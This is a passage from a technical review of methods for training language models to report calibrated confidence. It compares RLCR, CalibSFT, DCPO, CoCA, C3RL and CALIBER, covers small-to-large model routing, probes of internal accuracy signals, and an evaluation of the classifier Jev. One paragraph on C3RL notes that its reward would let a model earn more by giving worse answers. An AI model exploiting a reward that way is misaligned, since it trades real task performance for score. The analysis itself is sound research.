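RLCR looks better in the final tests than in the training curves. Its AUROC averaged 0.82 over eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model. The training program discarded questions whose eight responses were all right or all wrong. If the curves cover only the remaining questions, they leave out the very easy and very hard ones, which are the simplest to tell apart.

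### Fine-tuning toward a wider range

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Unlike RLCR's warm-up, which contained no confidence numbers, it mainly teaches the numbers:

1. The untrained model answers each question 50 times.
2. Each response gets the same mixed confidence target as in DCPO, halfway between the question's success rate and its own result.
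3. The researchers draw equally many responses for each target value, 349 for each of 100 values. Otherwise, targets of exactly 0 and 1 would dominate.
4. The model imitates the reasoning and answers of right responses only, but the confidence targets of all responses. It can thus learn to state low confidence after a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

The true success rate stays optimal under a proper scoring rule because the expected loss depends only on the average target. For a target t between 0 and 1, the loss is t times the loss for a right answer plus (1 − t) times the loss for a wrong one. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the measured success rate and the individual 0/1 results both average 60%, and so does any mixture of them. The mixed target has about a quarter of the variance of the 0/1 result.

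The proof does not cover the fine-tuning, which imitates text instead of minimizing a scoring rule. On a question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time, the targets are about 0.80 for right answers and 0.30 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right would learn to write "0.80" six times in ten and "0.30" four times, and might never write "0.60". Drawing equally from all targets moves the training further from the conditions of the proof, as the paper acknowledges. After CalibSFT alone, ECE on GSM8K rose from 0.03 to 0.31 because the model had become far too unsure of school problems that it solved 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning with RLCR brought ECE back to 0.03. Scattered confidence values are an acceptable starting point if later training can select among them.

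On mathematics, fine-tuning on the mixed target gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the success rate alone and 0.68 for the response's own result alone. Training only the confidence tokens reduced accuracy from 59.3% to 43.6%, so the model also has to be trained on correct solutions. Equal sampling hardly changed calibration, but it reduced the share of responses at the three most common confidence values from 92% to 47%. These comparisons only cover models before reinforcement learning, so they don't show which parts of the recipe matter afterwards.

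### Five methods with and without the new start

The researchers tested CalibSFT with RLCR, DCPO, Rewarding Doubt (applied after correctness-only training) and two methods from 2026, CoCA and C3RL.

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoCA, in which the model states its confidence before it answers. Because the model has seen only the question, the target is the group success rate, and the penalty is the squared distance from it. As in DCPO, the confidence tokens and the answer tokens get separate rewards. In the paper's own tests with Qwen2.5-7B, CoCA stated its confidence within about 10 tokens, compared with 840 for RLCR on mathematics. But RLCR states its confidence after the solution is finished, and its AUROC on mathematics was 0.85, compared with 0.73 for CoCA. Across three model sizes, CoCA was 1.7 to 2.6 points less accurate on mathematics than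 a model trained only for correctness.

C3RL comes from Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*. The model states a confidence from 1 to 10, and the reward has three parts:

- 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- A bonus β if confidence is above 5 and the answer is right, or at most 5 and the answer is wrong. Otherwise, the model loses β.
- A bonus for solving a question that the untrained model missed ten times out of ten, and an equal penalty for missing one that it always solved.

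Yang and colleagues say that RLCR drifts toward stating only 1 or 10, while C3RL gives finer gradations. Yet C3RL's reward is the same for every confidence from 6 to 10, so it can't train a model to distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% chance. Without the reward's third part, an answer whose chance p of being correct is below one half earns β + (1 − 2β)p on average if the model states low confidence. If β were above one half, the model would therefore earn more by giving worse answers.

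In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, C3RL and RLCR were equally accurate on text questions, but C3RL had a lower average expected calibration error (ECE), 0.107 against 0.163. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, C3RL was 3.4 points more accurate than RLCR but had a higher ECE, 0.159 against 0.112.

The table shows what happened when each method started from CalibSFT instead of the ordinary model. It averages eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension, and all training used mathematics problems:

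| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Others: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3% → 67.2% | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.145 → 0.086 | 44.0% → 45.7% | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.312 → 0.182 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% → 67.6% | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.169 → 0.143 | 43.7% → 45.6% | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.240 → 0.189 |
| CoCA | 63.6% → 65.1% | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.200 → 0.185 | 43.7% → 45.6% | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.241 → 0.189 |
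| DCPO | 64.7% → 64.8% | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.122 → 0.104 | 44.0% → 44.8% | 0.68 → 0.73 | 0.324 → 0.173 |
| C3RL | 65.6% → 66.2% | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.281 → 0.144 | 43.4% → 44.6% | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.480 → 0.174 |

Every average improved, and when the researchers repeated the RLCR and DCPO runs with three random seeds, the differences in calibration and AUROC were much larger than the variation between runs. The ordinary C3RL model stated the same confidence value in 83% of its mathematics responses, which fits a reward that distinguishes only two levels.

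More than nine tenths of the accuracy gain on the other benchmarks came from one set of reasoning puzzles, where reinforcement learning had lowered the model's accuracy. The untrained model solved 52.9% of the puzzles, the model trained with RLCR alone solved 31.8%, and the model trained with CalibSFT and then RLCR solved 42.3%.

ECE fell in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and benchmark and rose in the rest. With DCPO on DROP, a reading test, it rose from 0.02 to 0.14 while AUROC improved from 0.59 to 0.76. The original model had stated a confidence close to its average accuracy on every question, so the change was arguably worthwhile. But DCPO's ECE also rose by 0.03 to 0.04 on each of the three AIME competitions. Calibration errors remained large on factual questions. RLCR's ECE on PopQA fell from 0.48 to 0.32, which is still far too high to take the model's stated confidence at face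 value.

### One confidence before reasoning and one after

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates the two targets that CalibSFT and DCPO mix. The model states one confidence before it reasons, with the group success rate as its target, and another after it answers, with that response's own result as its target.

One test problem is to find how many people each flu patient infects per round, given that 196 people are infected after two rounds. The model started with 80% confidence. It then set up the wrong equation, found that no whole number solved it, guessed 14 anyway and lowered its confidence to 30%. If the model usually solves this problem, a group target would reward it for staying near 80% even after this attempt had failed, while a target based on this attempt's own result would reward the drop to 30%.

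If the model states its confidence before reasoning, the choice of target should matter less than Finlay and colleagues suggest. The model can't yet know how this attempt will turn out, so under either target the best confidence it can state is its success rate on the question. Averaging over the group only makes the target less noisy.

The first confidence also suffers from concentrated values. All responses to a question share one group target, so if they state similar first confidence, their rewards for it hardly differ. The rewards for correctness and final confidence vary much more, so they dominate the total. In early attempts, the first confidence collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. The researchers therefore trained only the first confidence for the first 400 of 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 of 500 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

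They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, all trained on Big-Math problems with the same algorithm. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC, and CALIBER's figures are for its second confidence:

| Model, and position and target of confidence | Big-Math | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness-only reward | 0.211, 0.50 | 0.609, 0.50 | 0.317, 0.67 | 0.789, 0.63 |
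| 7B, after, own result (RLCR) | 0.092, 0.75 | 0.149, 0.60 | 0.161, 0.81 | 0.546, 0.66 |
| 7B, after, group | 0.079, 0.79 | 0.218, 0.62 | 0.121, 0.84 | 0.464, 0.66 |
| 7B, before, group (like CoCA) | 0.070, 0.68 | 0.387, 0.55 | 0.130, 0.61 | 0.661, 0.56 |
| 7B, after, mixed (like DCPO) | 0.059, 0.78 | 0.127, 0.60 | 0.141, 0.79 | 0.540, 0.67 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028, 0.81 | 0.093, 0.59 | 0.082, 0.81 | 0.296, 0.67 |
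| 30B, correctness-only reward | 0.162, 0.53 | 0.400, 0.50 | 0.418, 0.51 | 0.942, 0.51 |
| 30B, after, own result (RLCR) | 0.029, 0.81 | 0.130, 0.62 | 0.144, 0.81 | 0.437, 0.67 |
| 30B, after, group | 0.039, 0.79 | 0.090, 0.73 | 0.183, 0.87 | 0.492, 0.68 |
| 30B, before, group (like CoCA) | 0.023, 0.51 | 0.190, 0.57 | 0.183, 0.50 | 0.756, 0.49 |
| 30B, after, mixed (like DCPO) | 0.027, 0.81 | 0.100, 0.70 | 0.119, 0.84 | 0.374, 0.60 |
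| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022, 0.80 | 0.025, 0.73 | 0.111, 0.86 | 0.399, 0.67 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE in every test except SimpleQA with the larger model. Its ranking of answers was seldom the best but usually close. Its accuracy on Big-Math was 0.9 points below the correctness-only model's at 7 billion parameters and 1.6 points below at 30 billion. On GPQA, the larger model was right 58.0% of the time with CALIBER and 59.9% with the correctness-only reward, but only 42.8% with RLCR. The Big-Math results are somewhat too favorable for all the methods, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which checkpoint to report.

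The evidence is mixed on whether matching each target to its position causes these gains. When models stated confidence after the answer, those trained on the group target ranked answers at least as well as those trained on the response's own result in most comparisons, though in theory the group target discards what the model learns while reasoning. Much of AUROC probably comes from telling easy questions from hard ones, which a group target teaches well.

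The researchers also tested a version with the two targets swapped. CALIBER had a lower ECE than the swapped version in seven of eight comparisons, for instance 0.111 against 0.256 on TriviaQA with the larger model. But the swapped version had 400 steps of preliminary training at both model sizes, while CALIBER had 100 with the larger model, where most of the biggest gaps appeared. The order of training could account for some of the difference.

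The larger model's first confidence estimate was also nearly useless. On SimpleQA it averaged 88% before both right and wrong answers, although the model was right only 5% of the time. The second estimate averaged 53% for right answers and 44% for wrong ones. At this size, the improvement in the second estimate therefore can't have come from a good first one. The smaller model's first estimate was more informative, averaging 79% before right answers and 63% before wrong ones on Big-Math.

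### Handing questions to a larger model

Calibrated confidence can save money if a small, cheap model answers the questions it can and passes the rest to a large one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, built such a system, COREA, from Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The small model answers every question and states its confidence. If that confidence is below the large model's average accuracy, the large model answers instead.

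The small model's reward is its correctness score minus the absolute distance between its stated confidence and the group success rate. Absolute distance does less harm here than in DCPO, because every response to a question has the same target. The expected reward is highest when the model states the median of the success rates that different groups of eight responses would produce. If the model's true success rate is 60%, that median is 62.5%.

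The costs below are relative to using the large model for everything. They count output tokens at four times the price of input tokens and assume that prices rise in proportion to model size:

| System | DeepMath: accuracy, cost | Other mathematics: accuracy, cost | Science and common sense: accuracy, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 69.0% | 79.6% | 71.4% |
| Correctness-only small model, stated confidence | 57.6%, −82% | 72.6%, −71% | 62.7%, −80% |
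| Correctness-only small model, probe | 63.3%, −36% | 75.9%, −42% | 67.3%, −36% |
| Small model with Brier reward | 66.3%, +3% | 78.8%, −9% | 70.3%, −3% |
| COREA | 67.5%, −7% | 77.9%, −22% | 69.7%, −17% |

The correctness-only model was so overconfident that it sent only 1% of the DeepMath problems to the large model. COREA sent 60% and came within 1.5 points of the large model's accuracy, but it saved little because most questions incurred the cost of both models. Lowering the threshold from 0.69 to 0.4 saved another 14% and reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points, presumably because the large model also fails many of the questions to which the small one assigns the lowest confidence.

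Zhang and colleagues also compared six confidence rewards, and the results didn't follow the theory. A clipped log score against each response's own result did best, with an average ECE of 0.11. The squared distance from the group success rate, which is proper, did worst, at 0.31. They suspect the causes were unstable training and a fixed stopping point that suited some rewards better than others. They also note that the trained model still stated only a few distinct confidence values, so accuracy and cost changed abruptly when they moved the threshold.

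Starting from CalibSFT can reduce the number of questions a model passes to a stronger one. The researchers let Qwen3-8B pass mathematics questions to Qwen3.7-Flash, and used half the questions to find a threshold that would keep the loss of accuracy below two points with 95% confidence. The CalibSFT start lowered the share of questions passed on from 46% to 39% with RLCR, and from 83% to 33% with DCPO. The guarantee holds only for new questions of the same kind as those used to set the threshold.

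Confidence can also determine how many times one model should try a question. Yang and colleagues add up the confidence behind each answer as the samples come in, and stop sampling once the leading answer's total is far enough ahead. On text questions outside the training data, their C3RL model needed an average of 5.2 samples to match the accuracy of a majority vote over 64. A similar rule that counts votes without confidence needed 12.9.

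## What is learned and whether it carries to new tasks

A confidence threshold fitted on one set of questions can fail on another, because calibration depends on both the model and the questions. When the same model states 70% confidence, it can be right about 70% of the time on one set and far more or less often on another.

### One stated probability, two base rates

In a blog post about Jev, a commercial classifier, Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, considers companies that define spam in the same way but receive different mail. Suppose two companies use a filter that states a 70% chance of spam for 14% of all spam and for 6% of all legitimate email. Each company receives 10,000 emails:

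| Company | Spam among all emails | Spam rated 70% | Legitimate email rated 70% | Actual share of spam at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| B | 10% | 140 | 540 | 21% |

The filter is calibrated at company A, but when it states 70% at company B, it is overconfident by 49 points. The correct odds at company B are the stated odds, 7 to 3, multiplied by the ratio of company B's base odds of spam to company A's. That ratio is 1/9, so the correct odds are about 0.26, a probability of about 21%. The base rate doesn't affect AUROC, because AUROC compares spam with legitimate email pair by pair.

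When a language model rates its own answers, the base rate is its accuracy on the test. A model that stated its exact chance of answering each question correctly would be calibrated on every test, because that chance does not depend on the other questions. But real models give the same number to questions of different difficulty. For example, if a model says "70%" for two equally large groups of questions and gets 90% of one group and 50% of the other right, it is calibrated on the two groups together but overconfident by 20 points on a test with only the harder group.

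The transfer results of earlier methods mostly fit this account, since ranking tends to carry over better than the level of confidence. In Lin and colleagues' tests, stated numbers were the best calibrated of five methods on questions with many right answers and the worst on multiplication and division. Kadavath and colleagues' output head, trained on trivia, ranked arithmetic questions well, but its probabilities were far off. Kapoor and colleagues' training improved AUROC on programming problems for every model but improved ECE for only one. RLCR's ECE was much higher on new datasets than on HotpotQA, while its AUROC hardly changed.

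CALIBER is an exception, because its smaller model had much worse ECE and AUROC on SimpleQA than on Big-Math. A change in base rate alone would not have affected the AUROC, so the signs of error that the model had learned to use were probably weaker on SimpleQA.

### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, studied which signs a trained model uses to predict its accuracy. They trained ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to predict whether they would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. (The paper gives 9 billion as the upper limit, but its list includes phi-4, which has 14 billion.) The models predicted before answering, without written reasoning.

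With multiple-choice questions, the researchers could calculate two quantities exactly, without sampling. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its output consistency is

1 − H / ln M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. With four options, the first of which is correct:

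| Probabilities of the four options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 25% each | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same consistency, although the model is nearly always right in one and nearly always wrong in the other. Confidence based on consistency would be equally high for both.

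The questions came from MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 questions in 14 subject categories), MedMCQA (about 120,000 medical questions) and a generated set of 120,000 arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had four-option and ten-option versions, making five datasets in all. The researchers held out whole categories for testing. Models trained on MMLU-Pro, for example, were tested on computer science, history and philosophy. Models trained on arithmetic were tested on multiplication by a one-digit number, after training that included addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers and multiplication by larger numbers.

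The researchers applied low-rank fine-tuning to each model and trained a linear probe on its last layer to predict the original model's accuracy, using a squared-error loss. They repeated the training five times for every model and dataset.

Before training, the models wrote their confidence as a percentage, and its correlation with accuracy averaged 0.04. After training, a probe predicted accuracy instead, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the held-out categories. The correlation rose for every model and dataset. But because the method of measuring confidence also changed, these figures do not show how much of the increase came from fine-tuning. Fitting a probe to the unmodified models would have helped to separate the two effects. A high correlation also does not establish calibration, because a prediction that is always half the true accuracy has a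 correlation of 1.

Whether the predictions followed accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the test. For Qwen3.5-9B on MedMCQA, they correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. They never fell below 25%, which is chance level with four options. The model's accuracy was close to zero on many questions where it firmly preferred a wrong answer, and its predictions for many of these questions were far too high. On four-option arithmetic, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

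The researchers then tested every trained model on the held-out categories of all five datasets. The last column subtracts the correlation with consistency from the correlation with accuracy, so a positive number means that confidence followed accuracy more closely:

| Training data | Test data | Average difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |
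| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The arithmetic-trained models' stated confidence thus tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on other tasks. The stated confidence of models trained on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA tracked consistency even on new subjects from the same benchmark.

To examine individual questions, Yax and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. For each of the 38,581 test questions, they measured the average distance to the 100 nearest questions in each training set. They also measured whether the predicted confidence was closer to accuracy or to consistency. Predictions tended to lean more toward consistency for questions further from the training data, with a correlation of 0.49, which means distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

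Arithmetic probably accounts for much of this relationship, because the arithmetic problems closely resemble one another and were the only ones on which accuracy tracking carried over to the test categories. A second set of training runs supports this. In these runs, the probe was in the middle of the network instead of at the end, to check whether it was simply copying consistency from the last layer, which determines the answer probabilities. Most of the accuracy tracking on arithmetic disappeared, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07. Confidence still followed consistency, so copying from the last layer does not explain the link between them.

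Early in training, the models' confidence predictions learned to follow the consistency of their answers. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, predictions later matched accuracy almost perfectly for the training questions but still followed consistency for the held-out subjects. Yax and colleagues compare the ability to match accuracy to an outside observer's knowledge of the model's track record. Following consistency may carry over to new subjects because consistency is available for any question. However, a model can be as consistent when it is wrong as when it is right, and it may have no internal signal that distinguishes the two cases.

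Consistency is still a useful guide on subjects where the answers a model gives consistently are nearly always right. If 95% of those answers are right in geography but only 60% in medicine, high confidence will be justified in geography and misleading in medicine. Such differences between subjects would make confidence too high or too low overall, as it is with the earlier methods on new tasks.

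The experiment did not test those methods directly. It used small models compressed to 4 bits per weight, a single embedding model and confidence read from a probe. An RLCR model states its confidence after writing a solution, which may reveal a contradiction or a missing fact that was not available to a prediction made beforehand.

### Signals inside the model

If a model already has information about whether its answers are correct, training may only have to connect that information to the stated number. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such information in models with no confidence training. They had each model answer every question 50 times and fitted a linear probe to predict the share of correct answers from the model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the probe's output and measured accuracy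 was 0.80. On test questions, such a probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy.

A second probe predicted the confidence that the model states when asked. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when it states a confidence.

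The angle alone is weak evidence for this. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, and probes with perpendicular directions can still give correlated outputs if the activations themselves are correlated. A second comparison took the average difference in activations between high and low confidence and measured its similarity to the average difference between high and low accuracy. The similarity was up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply.

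The researchers also changed stated confidence directly by adding a fixed vector to the activations. They built it from mathematics problems and used it on other subjects. On MMLU, it moved the average confidence of Llama-3.1-8B from 19% down to 4% or up to 76%, depending on the vector's sign and strength. For Qwen2.5-7B, the range was only 58% to 69%. This shows that control over how confident a model sounds carries over between subjects, but not that the accuracy signal does, because the vector changes the stated number whether or not the answer is right. The accuracy probe may also partly measure consistency, which is closely related to accuracy on questions that a model usually gets right.

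Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, studied the same connection after training a model on factual questions using GRPO with the RLCR reward. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating 35.8% would have given a Brier score of 0.23, so the model had learned to separate right from wrong answers as well as to lower its confidence. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

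The researchers examined which confidence digits each layer of the network favored. In the original model, the last layers favored high digits after both right and wrong answers. After training, they favored low digits after many wrong answers. Most of the model's internal representation stayed similar, which supports the view that training sharpened an existing signal. The result also shows that a model can solve a problem and rate its answer in the same reply and still be well calibrated, despite the opposed directions that Miao and Ungar found in untrained models.

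A probe shows what a program can extract from the model's activations, while Guo, Gu and colleagues measured the confidence number that a reader sees. Neither result establishes that a model can detect its own confident errors on an unfamiliar subject.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

One kind of calibration training carries over more widely, but it has a different aim, which is to make the random numbers a model gives over many requests follow the distribution the user asked for. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to do this. The prompt names the distribution, so the trainer knows the correct probability of every output.

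The experiments used two kinds of target. Hard targets are numbers drawn from the distribution, which the model learns to imitate. Soft targets give the correct probability of each possible next token. Suppose the possible outputs are 10, 11 and 20, all equally likely, and each digit is one token. The soft target for the first digit is then 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. After a 1, the second digit should be 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each.

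Ordinary imitation works when the user wants random numbers, because the goal is for the model to assign the right probabilities to its tokens. The same method fails to teach stated confidence from labels of "100%" and "0%".

Training covered 24 families of distributions, and the test used 12 others. Some of these closely resembled the training families, such as a bell curve cut off at both ends, while others were new kinds, such as a distribution with four separate peaks. The researchers sampled 1,000 numbers per prompt and measured the distance between the distribution of those numbers and the target distribution. Both methods reduced this distance by a median factor of two to four.

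The effect also carried over to ordinary language. When the prompt asked for a random city or animal, the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability grew by a factor of 10 to 100. Some models got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

Baldelli and colleagues distinguish sampling from a given distribution from calibration about whether an answer is correct. Their prompts state or imply the distribution, so the model does not have to judge its own knowledge. A model could learn to generate random numbers very well and still be certain of a false date.

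### Jev, a classifier sold as calibrated

TypeSafe, a company founded by former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida, released Jev in September 2026. A program sends Jev a description of a situation and a list of questions, and Jev returns probabilities instead of text. The questions can be about which option to choose, where something falls on a scale, or whether a statement is true.

Almeida (2026) says in the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, that TypeSafe trained Jev with "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" and that all its answers come with calibrated probabilities. A table in the post explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". A model that is overconfident at every level could fit that description, because it only requires confidence to rank answers by accuracy. TypeSafe has not published the training method, so outsiders can judge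 only the results.

Molas applies the base-rate argument to the claim. Jev gives both companies the same probability for the same email and prompt, so it can't be calibrated for both. A company could put its base rate into the prompt, but Jev may not use it well. Molas links to posts in which Jev gave a fair coin a 92% chance of landing heads. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, quotes a similar test with a fair die. In 400 trials, Jev chose face 1 every time, with an average probability of 83%. The inputs in these stress tests contain no information about which outcome will occur, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary classification. But they show that Jev can output a wrong probability even when the prompt gives the correct one.

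The largest independent test gives Jev considerable credit. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, sent it 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets, without tuning prompts on the test data. They put the same requests to two general-purpose open models and read the probabilities of the answer tokens directly. The table gives ECE with all answers of each kind pooled:

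| Kind of question | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between options | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Single yes-or-no question | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes-or-no labels for one text | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

The first row is Jev's best result, but 63% of the answers in that row come from three large datasets. Jev's average ECE over the 22 choice datasets was 0.061, and it was overconfident on 20 of them. Its ECE was highest where its accuracy was low, reaching 0.279 on a dataset of emotion labels, where it was right 58.5% of the time. Averaged over all 33 datasets with choice or yes-or-no questions, Jev's ECE was 0.074 and Qwen's was 0.075. So the published evidence doesn't show that TypeSafe's special training generally gives better calibration than the token probabilities of a good open model.

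The third row shows the base-rate problem. One task asks which of 28 emotions a comment expresses, with a separate yes-or-no question for each. Over all tasks of this type, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 20.9%, but "yes" was correct only 4.1% of the time. The difference between these averages equals the ECE of 0.168, so Jev's probabilities must have been too high at practically every level. Deußer and colleagues explain that Jev answers each question separately, so it has no indication that only one or two emotions usually apply. Jev still ranked the labels well, with an average AUROC of 0.87 on the emotions.

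Jev's confidence is useful for deciding which answers to check. On Banking77, a benchmark for sorting customer messages into 77 categories, its accuracy was 79.7% overall and 96.3% on the half of its answers with the highest confidence.

Some of the good results may come from questions the model saw in training. On MMLU, Jev scored 94.3% on subjects that require calculation and 91.3% on the others, although it writes no intermediate steps and both open models did worse on the calculation subjects. The researchers consider training on MMLU questions the most plausible explanation, but could not confirm it. If they are right, the MMLU questions are close to Jev's training data, where Yax and colleagues found that confidence follows accuracy best.

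Islam, an engineer at the software company Verne, ran a smaller test on Banking77. Jev was right 79.5% of the time with an average confidence of 88.1%. Its ECE was 0.086, almost the same as the 0.087 that Deußer and colleagues measured on that dataset. The company's figures come from a blog post, but this agreement makes them more credible. Answers given with full confidence were right 97.5% of the time, but those given with 60% to 70% confidence were right only 44% of the time. A simple rescaling of the probabilities, fitted on 50 labeled messages, lowered the median ECE on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059.

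Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, used Jev to turn Texas police reports of road crashes into statistics. By Islam's account, they found that its probabilities were not extreme enough, the opposite of its error on Banking77, and that recalibration cut the pooled error from 0.023 to 0.007. A company that had lowered Jev's confidence because of the Banking77 results would have made its calibration worse on the crash reports. Rafe and Das argue that users must measure calibration against an outside reference instead of relying on a vendor's description.

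### Training for one organization

*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) lists similar models that Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI were offering by late October. Another response to the base-rate problem is to train a small, specialized model on the decisions of the organization that will use it.

*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this kind from the company Softplan. Its main example is a public legal office that receives court communications in Portuguese and must decide which unit handles each one and how urgent it is. The model has the same three question types as Jev. Its trained body has 110 million parameters, small enough to run on the organization's own computers.

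Training applies proper scoring rules directly to the model's probabilities. Since the trainer knows the correct label and the model outputs a probability for every option, the trainer can calculate the score and its gradient exactly. This method has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but avoids the noise from sampling.

The model first learns the format of the questions, then how to choose between written descriptions of units in fictitious organizations, and finally the real domain. Because it reads the descriptions instead of memorizing the units, it doesn't need retraining when the office changes its organization chart. The options can also include "none of these", with a probability that the designers calibrate separately.

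In this design, the model still answers each question without seeing the others, a feature that Deußer and colleagues connect with Jev's excess of "yes" answers. This need not cause the same error in a narrow model. If only 4% of court communications involve a freeze of public funds, training on the office's own documents can teach the model that rate. If the mix of documents changed, the model would have to learn a new rate.

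The evidence for these models is still thin. All the listed authors work at Softplan, and their validation uses public and synthetic data. A first model trained on real legal documents agreed with the language model already in use on 91% of held-out documents. This agreement doesn't show whether the probabilities are calibrated, and both models could be wrong on the same documents. Antunes and colleagues leave the evaluation on real data to a companion paper.
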